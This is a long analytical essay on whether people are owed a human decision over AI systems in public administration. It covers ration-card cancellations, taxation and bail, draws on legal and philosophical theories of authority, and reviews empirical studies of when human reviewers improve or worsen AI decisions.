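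Huq would rather correct the system's data than its individual decisions, because that could help everyone the system classifies. He accepts that reviewing individual cases may help diagnose problems in the system. An office may not know that its system mixes up the records of people who share a name until one of them complains. That person's family also needs its grain before the next version of the software is ready.

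Huq's discussion of wider effects is more persuasive. Requiring a human decision makes it more expensive for the state to use its power, which could be valuable if the alternative were a fleet of armed drones that needed no operators. Human decisions can also leave room for the law to develop. But Huq doubts that scattered individuals could limit a powerful state or company by each demanding a human decision. Regular audits, or measures to break up concentrations of power, would address the problem more directly.

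Huq tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the system could not rely on flawed training data and would have to meet common industry standards. It would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality, though he admits that more work is needed to say when a system does so.

Such a right could help families with common names a great deal, because a court could order the office to repair the matching for all of them, whereas a human reviewer might help only those who complained. But if a well-calibrated system wrongly refused a family, that family might have no claim. Huq thinks the most pertinent question about Catherine Taylor is whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it made a mistake in her case. That is hard to accept when the mistake leaves someone without food or a home. A state could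 owe people both a well-tested system and a quick way to correct individual mistakes, and a human would not have to make the corrections if a machine made them better.

### Whether it should be a human right

In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, Shany (2023) compares this right with earlier proposals for new human rights. Advocates and lawmakers have offered three kinds of support for such rights: moral claims, an analysis of the problem the right would address, and broad political backing. These mostly describe how new rights have been justified, so a proposal could have all three and still be unwise.

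Some of these moral arguments would last longer than others. Concerns about ignored facts and false explanations justify only a statute, which lawmakers could repeal once machines could take objections into account and explain their decisions truthfully. A permanent right to a human decision needs an argument that would hold even if machines were accurate. The need for felt understanding and the ideal of role-reversibility both meet that test, and the claim that people should make moral exceptions to the law may meet it too. All three have more force in a criminal trial or a custody case than in a dispute over who owns a lorry.

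A treaty that guaranteed a human decision without requiring a genuine review would entitle the father to nothing better than the careless judge.

Huq traces European political support for a right to a human decision to a French law of 1978, which said that no court or administrative decision that assessed human conduct could rest on an automated profile of the person. In 1995, an EU directive required every member state to create a similar right, which Article 22 of the GDPR later replaced. Support elsewhere is weaker. India's data protection law contains no such right, and the United Kingdom has loosened its version. Huq found that the French law and the directive had little practical effect, and he found little evidence of what concerns had led the EU to include the right in 1995. Lawmakers supported the right for decades without making clear what it was for, so courts have little guidance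 on whether a careless judge's signature satisfies it.

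## Legitimacy: whether the better decision-maker has the right to decide

If an AI system makes better decisions than an official, perhaps she ought to obey it. The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority, the service conception, seems to support this, although he developed it to explain when people should obey governments and other human authorities. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks how anyone can have a duty to put another person's judgment before their own. He answers that authority can be justified as a service to those who obey it, if it meets two conditions:

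- under the *normal justification condition*, people must comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by trying to follow the authority than by not doing so;
- under the *independence condition*, the matter must be one on which complying with those reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.

In Raz's example, experts know better than most people which drugs are dangerous, so people who follow the law on drug safety avoid harming themselves and others. The law might lose its claim to obedience if it served drug companies instead of patients. But a patient may need to decide for herself whether to take a drug, even if a doctor would choose better.

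### How an accurate machine could qualify

Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains obedience with the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. Ideally, the board has already weighed the reasons for and against the toys, so its rule replaces those reasons, and a member who accepts its authority does not weigh them again. In the ration office, an official obeys the system in this sense only if its recommendation replaces her own assessment of the file, rather than serving as one piece of evidence in it.

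Suppose again that officials working alone wrongly cancel 60 cards in 1,000 and the system wrongly cancels 40. An official already has a reason to cancel the cards of ineligible families and no others, and she would comply with it better by obeying the system. It hardly matters whether she decides for herself, because the grain isn't hers. Raz doesn't object to relying on machines as such, and mentions alarm clocks and speed limiters as devices that people sensibly let make some decisions for them.

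The official would not have to obey the system on everything because, as Placani explains, an authority's directive overrides only the reasons within its scope. A system that compares only names does not use dates of birth. If she notices that the lorry's owner and the father were born in different years, she can arguably act on this and still accept the system's authority over the facts it used.

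She also needs grounds for believing that the system is accurate. Placani takes Raz's theory to require that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate, and doubts that they can. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, finds it hard to tell whether Raz assumes this. *Authority and Expertise* describes a related problem. An expert's authority makes up for other people's unreliability, so it is justified only if that unreliability does not cause much the same problem for a policy of obeying the expert. For example, an official who misjudges files may also misjudge the vendors selling the system.

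For lorries, an office could solve this problem by checking 1,000 past cancellations against the vehicle register. That would not work where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, or where nobody can assess the system's reasoning. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which discusses a possible governing role for a superintelligence, reads Raz as limiting his argument to authorities whose performance people can still evaluate independently. People who followed a superintelligence's economic plan might not know for years whether they had been wise to do so.

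### What deciding for oneself protects

Raz gives several reasons why deciding for oneself can be more important than deciding well. Parents let children make some bad choices so that they learn to choose. Where custom expects people to choose their own spouse, nobody else can do it for them, however good the match. Raz also thinks that people are not fully themselves if agents, automata or superiors make too many of their decisions. But at the scene of an accident, rescuers should obey whoever is coordinating them, because lives depend on it.

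None of these reasons gives a family a claim to have an official, rather than a machine, decide whether to cancel its ration card. The family doesn't make the decision in either case. The independence condition supports a patient who wants to refuse a treatment recommended by an AI system much better, because the alternative to the machine's decision is her own.

Citizens might still have a claim to make their laws together, even if they choose a worse law than a brilliant adviser would have written. Raz's normal justification condition does not easily explain this, because it bases an authority's legitimacy on how well people comply with their reasons by following it. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the condition fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. If so, an AI system could meet the condition and still have no right to govern.

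### Being right and being the boss

In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing what the law should be does not give anyone the right to make it. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" An argument from expertise to authority needs a further premise, and Estlund thinks the obvious candidates fail. Some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists or college graduates would govern better. A government cannot expect those citizens to accept expertise as a justification for forcing laws on them, even if the experts are right.

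Estlund was debating the economist Bryan Caplan, who had suggested giving a panel of economists the power to review laws. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan replies that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund accepts that there can be legitimate bosses, and that the test does not require the agreement of people with crazy views.

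Caplan has a point that 51 people are not entitled to rule 49 just because they outnumber them. But a democrat can defend voting without claiming that the majority knows best. According to *Cognitive Comparability*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on institutions that treat people as equals in a way they can recognise. Giving everyone one vote does this, unlike giving economists a veto. This defence doesn't rely on Estlund's test, so it avoids Caplan's charge of circularity.

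An AI system would struggle at least as much as a panel of economists to justify ruling because of what it knows. Citizens could reasonably doubt the company that trained it, its training data and the tests that supposedly proved its wisdom. Peter adds in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has robust enough expertise. This objection is weaker than Estlund's because it would disappear if a machine acquired that expertise. It also doesn't apply to questions such as who owns a lorry, which a clerk can establish beyond reasonable doubt.

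### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

In *The threat of algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher adapts Estlund's worry about rule by experts to computers. He warns that public decisions may come to depend on algorithms in ways that limit people's opportunities to take part. Citizens cannot usefully debate a decision if they don't understand how the government reached it. The threat grows as the systems improve, because a government has more reason to use a system that gives better results, even if fewer people can follow it.

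Danaher considers two responses, resisting such systems and accommodating them, and expects neither to succeed without putting at risk other things that people value in public decisions. For example, if a city refuses to use an opaque system that predicts which buildings will catch fire, people may die in fires the city could have prevented. If the city uses the system and trains a few specialists to interpret it, most residents will understand it no better than before.

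*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations towards the public. For instance, an unexplained cancellation can deprive a family of a fair chance to appeal. On this view, a government could use a system that few people understood if everyone could still check and contest the results that affected them.

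This reply seems right for individual decisions. Most people can't follow how an official calculates a pension either, and they don't usually think this makes the pension illegitimate. But legislators, journalists and courts can work out the method and argue about whether it is fair. If nobody could do this for a system that set pension policy, citizens would lose some control over their government even if every pensioner received the right amount.

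### From the voters to the machine

In a parliamentary democracy, voters elect legislators, who pass a law on who may receive subsidised grain. The law gives officials the power to apply it, under a minister who answers to the legislature. If they apply it badly, the minister can correct them, the legislature can change the law, and voters can replace the legislators. An official's right to cancel a ration card comes from this chain. A neighbour who knew the vehicle register by heart might make fewer mistakes than the official, but he would have no right to cancel anyone's card.

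A machine could have the official's right to decide if it acquired that right in the same way. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) argues that legal authority always depends on a norm of the legal system that confers the power, and includes AI among the possible holders. Australia's legislature has authorised a system to make some decisions on business names. If an elected legislature openly did the same for cancelling ration cards, and could withdraw its permission, the answer to Estlund's question would be that the legislature made the system the boss on this one matter.

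Legal permission would not always be enough. A parliament that gave a machine the power to write all future laws, including those on elections, would have used the voters' authority to end their control. The chain can also break in a less obvious way. Suppose the law excludes households that own a lorry, but the vendor trains the system on past cancellations, and it learns that families from one village usually lose their cards. The system then starts to flag those families whether or not they own lorries. Nobody accountable to the voters chose this rule, and perhaps nobody knows about it.

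The machine is one more link in the chain only if someone with authority from the legislature chose the rule it applies. That person must also be able to check whether the machine still applies the rule, and correct it if it doesn't. A vendor that can change the rule in a software update without telling the office holds some public power that no law gave it. Human officials can break the chain too. If 1,000 of them each treat that village a little worse than the law allows, the minister may find the problem harder to discover and correct than a fault in one system.

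### Coglianese's defence of an automated state

Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, argues that automation could strengthen democratic control for much the same reason. American administrative law is meant to keep agencies faithful to the laws that empower them and to make them use expertise. Thousands of officials may neglect their duties or pursue their own interests, whereas an automated system follows the goal its designers gave it. The system may also be more accurate than human experts. The US Veterans Administration, for example, chose an algorithm to predict which veterans were at high risk of suicide because it did so better than experienced psychiatrists.

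If these are the values that matter, the state owes people good decisions, and whether a human or a machine makes them is less important. Coglianese concludes that most existing principles of American administrative law can accommodate machines that decide claims and even ones that make rules. An agency would have to explain a system's purpose and general design, show that it had considered the main alternatives, and test whether the system worked as intended, but it would not need to explain every result. He compares this with a food inspector who fines a company for storing food at too high a temperature. She must be able to show that her thermometer is accurate, but she does not have to explain how it works.

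The comparison holds for part of what a ration system does. A thermometer gives the inspector a reason to believe that the food is warm, and the inspector then issues a fine under a law. A ration system likewise provides evidence when it reports that a lorry is registered in the father's name. If it then cancels the card, it is also making the kind of decision the inspector makes, and testing its accuracy does not show that anyone gave it the power to do so.

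Lazar makes this point more generally in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). Showing that a decision was permissible justifies its content, but does not show that the procedure was legitimate or that the right person or body used the power. Coglianese could reply that a statute settles who has the power. That reply is good enough for many decisions, but it is less convincing if the agency no longer understands its own system. Calo and Citron point out in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that agencies have so much power because people trust their expertise and ability to respond to change. An agency that merely passes on a vendor's answers has weakened the case for giving it that power.

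Coglianese's argument also relied on American courts' habit of deferring to agencies. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended its practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. An agency can still ask judges to respect its technical findings, but it can't expect them to accept its reading of an unclear law, whether that reading came from an official or a machine.

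Coglianese wants to keep humans involved because he fears that an automated state would lack empathy. He thinks people should be able to talk to an official, express their views and hear that someone recognises their difficulties. None of this requires the official to make the decision. But an official who could sympathise but not get a mistake corrected might leave people angrier than before.

### Setting a tax and calculating a bill

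The theories diverge on questions such as taxation. Suppose a government has to choose between two tax plans, and an AI system can predict their effects on a typical group of 100 households with perfect accuracy. Under plan A, the 20 poorest households lose ₹5,000 each a year and the other 80 gain ₹10,000 each. Under plan B, every household gains ₹5,000 a year. The net gain is ₹700,000 under plan A and ₹500,000 under plan B, so a system that maximised total income would choose A.

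Many people would object that a rupee is worth more to a poor household. If a poor household's rupee counts *w* times as much, plan A is worth 800 − 100*w* and plan B is worth 400 + 100*w*, in thousands of rupees. The plans are equal when *w* is 2, and plan B is better when *w* is higher. The system's forecasts don't contain the right value of *w*, because that depends on how much people think the rich owe the poor.

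On Raz's theory, the system could still have a claim to decide if a correct value existed and the system reliably found it. The independence condition would then be the only obstacle, and someone would have to judge whether it matters more for citizens to set their taxes themselves or to have them set correctly. Placani doubts that people can always compare the two. Raz accepts that they sometimes can't, in which case there may be no answer to whether the authority is legitimate.

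Estlund's argument gives a clearer result. Because reasonable citizens disagree about *w*, the system's claim to know it cannot justify imposing a tax on them. Danaher would add that citizens lose part of their say if they cannot follow how the government arrived at the plan, even when parliament votes for it.

Coglianese is more favourable to the machine, but he also leaves the choice of *w* to people. He points out that a machine-learning system needs a goal stated in precise mathematical terms, and thinks this could push legislatures to be clearer about what they want. A parliament that had to publish its value of *w* would be more open than most. But legislators often agree on a law only because its aims are vague. If they left *w* blank, an unelected programmer would have to choose it for a tax policy that affected millions of people.

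Calculating what each person owes is different from setting the tax, which parliament has already done. If the rate is 10% on income above ₹500,000, a shopkeeper who earned ₹800,000 owes ₹30,000. The law already requires her to pay this, and an accurate machine helps her comply. Few people think it important to work out their own tax bill, so using the machine meets Raz's independence condition. She can check the sum herself, which largely answers Estlund's and Danaher's worries. An official who checked the bill might catch a mistake, but their approval would not make a correct bill more legitimate.

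Many cases lie between these two. For example, a woman might cook for her neighbours, who pay for the ingredients and give her a little extra. The law doesn't specify whether the extra money is taxable income. If a machine decides that it is and applies that answer to 200,000 similar households, it has made tax policy, although each decision looks like a routine application of the law. An official deciding for one household would have much less influence, but another official might decide the opposite for the household next door.

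Under the argument from legitimacy, an official need not examine all 200,000 cases. A tax authority with the power to interpret the law could decide the question once and publish its answer, subject to correction by the courts or parliament. The machine could then apply that answer to everyone. It would need to refer new questions to the authority, and a taxpayer who thought the published answer did not fit her case would need a way to say so.

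The score at which the ration system cancels a card is a similar choice. At a score of 80, it might cancel 1,000 cards, 40 of them by mistake. At 60, it might cancel 2,000, with 200 mistakes. Lowering the score would stop 840 more ineligible families from receiving subsidised grain, but it would also take grain from 160 more families entitled to it. The legislature, or a minister who answers to it, should decide whether to accept this trade-off. A vendor's engineer has no right to. If the legislature or minister has decided openly, and the law allows the system to apply the decision, a family has little reason, on grounds of democratic authority, to insist that an official also sign the letter cancelling its card.

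## Whether a human with the last word improves decisions

Even if a family has no democratic claim to an official's approval of an AI's decision, they may want it because the official might catch a mistake. But the official might also overturn a correct decision. A simple model shows when her review does more good than harm.

Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a household still qualifies for a ration card, and is right in a share *p* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *r* of its correct answers. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

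d(1 − p) > rp.

If the system is right in 95% of 1,000 cases, it makes 50 errors. A reviewer who catches half of them corrects 25. If she also overturns 5% of the 950 correct answers, she adds 47.5 errors, and the total rises from 50 to 72.5. To break even, she could overturn only about 2.6% of the correct answers. The same reviewer would have improved a worse system:

| System is right in | Errors per 1,000 | Errors she corrects (d = 50%) | Errors she adds (r = 5%) | Break-even r |
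|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 40 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 45 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 47.5 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 49.5 | 0.5% |

The more accurate an AI system is, the fewer errors a human reviewer can correct and the more correct answers she can wrongly overturn. If the system is right 99% of the time and she catches half of its errors, she does harm if she overturns more than about one in 200 of its correct answers. A reviewer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones overturns the same share of both, so she worsens the results of any system that is right more than half the time.

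The inequality counts all errors equally. If the 1,000 cases are all recommended cancellations, and wrongly taking a family's grain is twice as bad as wrongly leaving it, the reviewer of the 95% system does slightly more good than harm (50 against 47.5). With the 99% system, wrongly taking the grain would have to be about ten times as bad for the reviewer to do more good than harm. An office that cared only about hungry families would want a reviewer who caught even one wrongful cancellation, however many wrongful payments resulted.

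The values of *d* and *r* depend on what the reviewer can see, how much time she has and what happens to her if she is wrong, so an office has to measure both.

### What happens when people and AI work together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. In more than 95% of the arrangements that paired them, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer.

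People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did 0.23 worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Where the AI was better than the people, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Where the people were better, it did 0.46 better than the people alone.

In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people received AI advice on several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%, so giving people the last word lowered accuracy by four percentage points compared with the AI alone. When identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people managed 81% alone and 90% with its help, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing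 when to trust the AI. This is a guess, but it fits both results. It would be a problem for human review, because an office usually buys a system in the hope that it will outperform the staff.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. The results were similar: people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

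The 2026 figures should be read with caution. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. The outcomes include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. Supporting a law that gives a human the last word over a machine requires evidence that the human improves on the machine, but only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone and so could measure this. The others show only whether a tool helps a worker.

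### Judges who override bail scores

Bail decisions provide some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. The law there lets judges consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again.

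For a judge who released 70 of every 100 defendants, Angelova and colleagues asked what would have happened if she had released the 70 with the lowest risk scores instead. This keeps a lenient judge from looking bad just because she releases more people. Nobody knows how the defendants she detained would have behaved if released. But the court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so the behavior of defendants whom more lenient judges released gives a good idea.

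The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done no worse by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

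A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to favour the judge over the algorithm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw a risk assessment's recommendation. The judge departed from the recommendation in 30% of cases without seeing it and in about 25% after seeing it. Seeing it did not make the decisions more accurate, but following it automatically would have made them worse, because it would have meant cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble. Llama 3, an open language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts. These results are interim, and Llama 3 is now an old model.

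The two bail studies conflict less than they appear to. Angelova and colleagues made the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations as issued. A score can rank people well and still lead to too many recommendations for cash bail if the cut-off is too low. In that case, moving the cut-off might improve decisions as much as the judge's overrides do. The Wisconsin score may also be worse at ranking.

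Whether judges follow a recommendation also seems to depend on the consequences they would face for a mistake. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. She attributes this to judges risking less blame for a release the algorithm supported. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, with little change in missed court dates or new arrests.

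*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A judge who largely ignores a tool's scores avoids automation bias, but the court also gains little from the tool.

### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory system

The AI Act relies on human oversight to protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people provide that protection. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants had already done a set of sums and decided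 how much of a small loan to pay back. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from an AI that used the applicants' gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had advice from a fairer AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those using the first one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

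The warning did not change how closely people followed the advice. Without AI, the professionals had slightly favoured women. With the discriminatory AI, they favoured men and chose fewer Italians. The fairer AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than if they had tossed a coin. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time. Telling them to be more sceptical would not have solved this problem, because they already overturned a great many answers without concentrating on the ones that needed correcting.

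In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Only 13 people took part in the interviews and workshops. The stakes in the experiment were a few euros, so a bank's loan officers might be more careful, though they would also have less time and face pressure from managers and targets.

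### Doctors given right and wrong advice

Researchers can test this more directly in medicine, by giving doctors wrong advice on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

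According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Experience helped a good deal, but even very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

With these figures, the model implies that on the last 40 mammograms the inexperienced radiologists would have been right about 62% of the time and the very experienced ones about 71%, compared with 70% for the suggestions alone. A real product would probably be wrong less than 30% of the time, which would leave even the experts with fewer errors to correct. Radiologists might also become more careful with a product that had given them wrong suggestions before.

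Research on language models shows a similar difference between novices and experts. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases better after seeing a model's suggestions, while specialists did not improve. Biased answers from the model removed much of the benefit, and further reasoning by the model did not restore it.

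*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds, not probability). Wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they had been without advice. Junior staff and non-specialists were more likely to agree with wrong advice, and people generally deferred more when an answer was hard to check.

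A junior doctor may therefore gain the most from an AI system and be the least able to oversee it. A hospital that reports better diagnoses since its trainees began using AI has shown that the tool helps them, but not that they would notice its errors.

Access to a good AI model does not always improve human decisions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which physicians with access to GPT-4 reasoned no better than those with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. A later trial found a modest improvement. The copilot study instead tested an AI that made suggestions while the physician was still questioning a simulated patient. Its results support the view that timing and workflow matter as well as the model's ability, but also show signs of overreliance on the AI.

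Newer models could give physicians better advice while making their oversight harder to justify. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that studies often find that language models diagnose as well as physicians, and sometimes better. If a model's accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, a physician who used to improve its results may now make them worse, even though she hasn't changed. Patients would still be better off than before, but even better off if she intervened less often.

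### Green's objection to oversight policies

Ben Green argues in a 2022 paper on government algorithms that oversight policies let agencies shirk accountability. Wilson and colleagues also quote his claim in that paper that these policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, Green argues, the policies do harm by helping to "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

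Suppose a legislator worries that a ration system confuses people with the same name. The department promises that an official will review every cancellation, so she withdraws her objection and the department buys the system. If the official then catches few of the mistakes, families could end up worse off than without the promise, because the legislator might otherwise have insisted on fixing the name matching first.

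Green proposes requiring institutions to show that their oversight works before they rely on it. Usually, an office adopts a system, assigns someone to watch it and waits for complaints.

Green's demand seems right for the narrower purpose of deciding what an office may claim. An office that has never tested its reviewers should not cite them as a reason to accept a system that would be too inaccurate without them. One objection is that nobody ever asked officials to prove that they decided well without AI, and that waiting for proof can do harm. If the system wrongly cancels 20 fewer cards in every 1,000 cancellations than officials do alone, 20 more families lose their grain for every 1,000 cancellations the office makes the old way while it waits. That is a reason to adopt the system for its own accuracy, which the office could demonstrate without mentioning review.

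Proof also gets harder as systems improve. In the first example, the system is right 95% of the time, and the reviewer corrects 25 errors and adds about 48. An office that knew the true answer in all 1,000 cases would have good evidence that she was doing harm. If the system is right 99% of the time and she wrongly overturns just 1% of its correct answers, she corrects five errors and adds about ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The office would need nearly 5,000 cases to be likely to detect the harm. A national welfare agency could manage this, but a small hospital probably couldn't, so regulators might have to let such users rely on tests done elsewhere under similar conditions.

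### When the reviewer knows something the system doesn't

Most of the evidence for human review comes from cases where the reviewer had information or skill that the machine lacked. The 10% of judges who beat the bail algorithm apparently did so by using facts that the score left out. Angelova and colleagues also cite research in which AI predictions did not help radiologists on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

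An official in the ration office who looks only at the vehicle record the system used will probably add little. Her advantage comes from calling the father and comparing dates of birth, and she loses it if she has only 96 seconds.

An office could also give the system the dates of birth. The official would then have less to add, which the office should welcome because the change would help every family at once. But some facts will always arrive late or in a form that nobody planned for, such as a neighbour's remark that the lorry was scrapped last month. Someone has to be able to receive these facts, but that person need not sign every cancellation.

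The override model also leaves out what an office can learn from overrides about faults in the system. Gaube and colleagues call repairing such faults systemic oversight and distinguish it from correcting single outputs in real time. Suppose 20 of the system's 50 monthly errors come from mismatching people who share a name. An official who catches half of these spares ten families an error each month while she keeps reviewing, whereas repairing the matching process spares all 20. Finding such a fault could justify reviewing some files even if the review slightly increased errors at first, though a random sample might be enough to find it.

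### Ways to make review work better

Dividing the work between people and AI is one of the more promising changes. In most decision experiments, the AI and the human each answered the whole question, and the human then chose. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results, relative to both people alone and the better of the two alone, when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis had found just three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a clear effect.

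Dividing the work can also go badly wrong if the person who takes over in an emergency doesn't understand what the machine has been doing. The EDPS describes how Boeing expected software on its 737 MAX to handle routine adjustments while pilots dealt with anything unusual. The pilots had too little training and information about the software, and struggled to override it when it pushed the nose down. Two aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

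An office could also send people only the doubtful cases. Suppose the system that is right 95% of the time can mark 100 of its 1,000 answers as uncertain, and these contain 30 of its 50 errors. The reviewer who catches half the errors and spoils 5% of the correct answers would now correct 15 errors and add 3.5, leaving a total of 38.5, compared with 72.5 when she reviewed everything. At 20 minutes a file, she would also need about 33 hours instead of 333, and if she used some of the time saved to review each file more carefully, she might catch more than half the errors.

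This works only if the system flags uncertainty in the cases it is likely to get wrong. The EDPS warns that systems often fail to recognise situations they can't handle, and that even one that detects uncertainty may not pass the case to a human. A program that compares names would report full confidence in a match with the wrong lorry owner. The office would need its own rules, such as sending an official every match that lacks a date of birth, and would still have to check a sample of the cases the system classed as easy.

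The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit in their 2024 analysis, but in 2026 they found that people gained more from generative AI when it explained its answers. That gain is measured against people working alone, however. If explanations lead people to accept every answer, they will still do better than they did alone when the AI is usually right, but they may miss its errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. An explanation is more likely to help if the reviewer can check it, as she can check a registration number.

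Reviewers also need to learn whether they were right. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment complained that they never got this feedback. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, along with guidelines on when to override the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues also want someone to check the overrides for bias.

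Decision-makers don't get such feedback automatically. A bail judge finds out when someone she released commits a crime, but never learns that someone she detained would have stayed out of trouble. An official who wrongly approves a cancellation hears about it only if the family complains. The office could call 50 randomly chosen families a month and tell each official how her decisions turned out.

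The office could then give the power to override to the people who use it well. The study of bail judges suggests that seniority is a poor guide to who they are, so the office would have to measure how well each person overrides. Training might also help, since Angelova and colleagues think judges could learn to focus on the relevant facts that the algorithm leaves out. Restricting overrides to a few people would be harder to reconcile with laws that require each authorised official to apply her own mind. The office might instead let everyone override but have a second person check the overrides of those with poor records.

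### How often a good reviewer should disagree

A reviewer who always agrees with the system has no effect on its decisions, and one who often overrides a good system will make them worse. If the system is right 95% of the time, at most 50 overrides in 1,000 cases can be corrections, and every override beyond those 50 adds an error. A reviewer who overrides more than 100 answers therefore adds more errors than she removes, however skilled she is. For a system that is right 99% of the time, the limit is 20 overrides.

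A high override rate can be justified if the system is poor. The Wisconsin judge who saw the recommendations overrode about a quarter of them, which could reduce errors only if at least one recommendation in eight was wrong. That is quite possible, since the system recommended requiring bail far more often than the judge thought necessary. In hiring, by contrast, a study cited by Angelova and colleagues found that managers who more often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees.

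Careful review of an accurate AI system can be hard to distinguish from rubber-stamping, which regulators rightly suspect when an official almost never disagrees. If the system is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 99% of the time, almost as often as someone who approved every answer without opening a file. If a regulator pressed the perfect reviewer to override 5% of the answers to prove that she was paying attention, she would have to overturn 50 in every 1,000, and at least 40 of those would be correct.

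A better measure is the share of her overrides that were right. If both kinds of error are equally bad, more than half must be right for the overrides to improve decisions. If wrongly cancelling a family's card is twice as bad as wrongly keeping one, a little over a third is enough. The office can work out that share only by going back to the files she changed and checking who owned the lorry.

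## AI agents that act without waiting for approval

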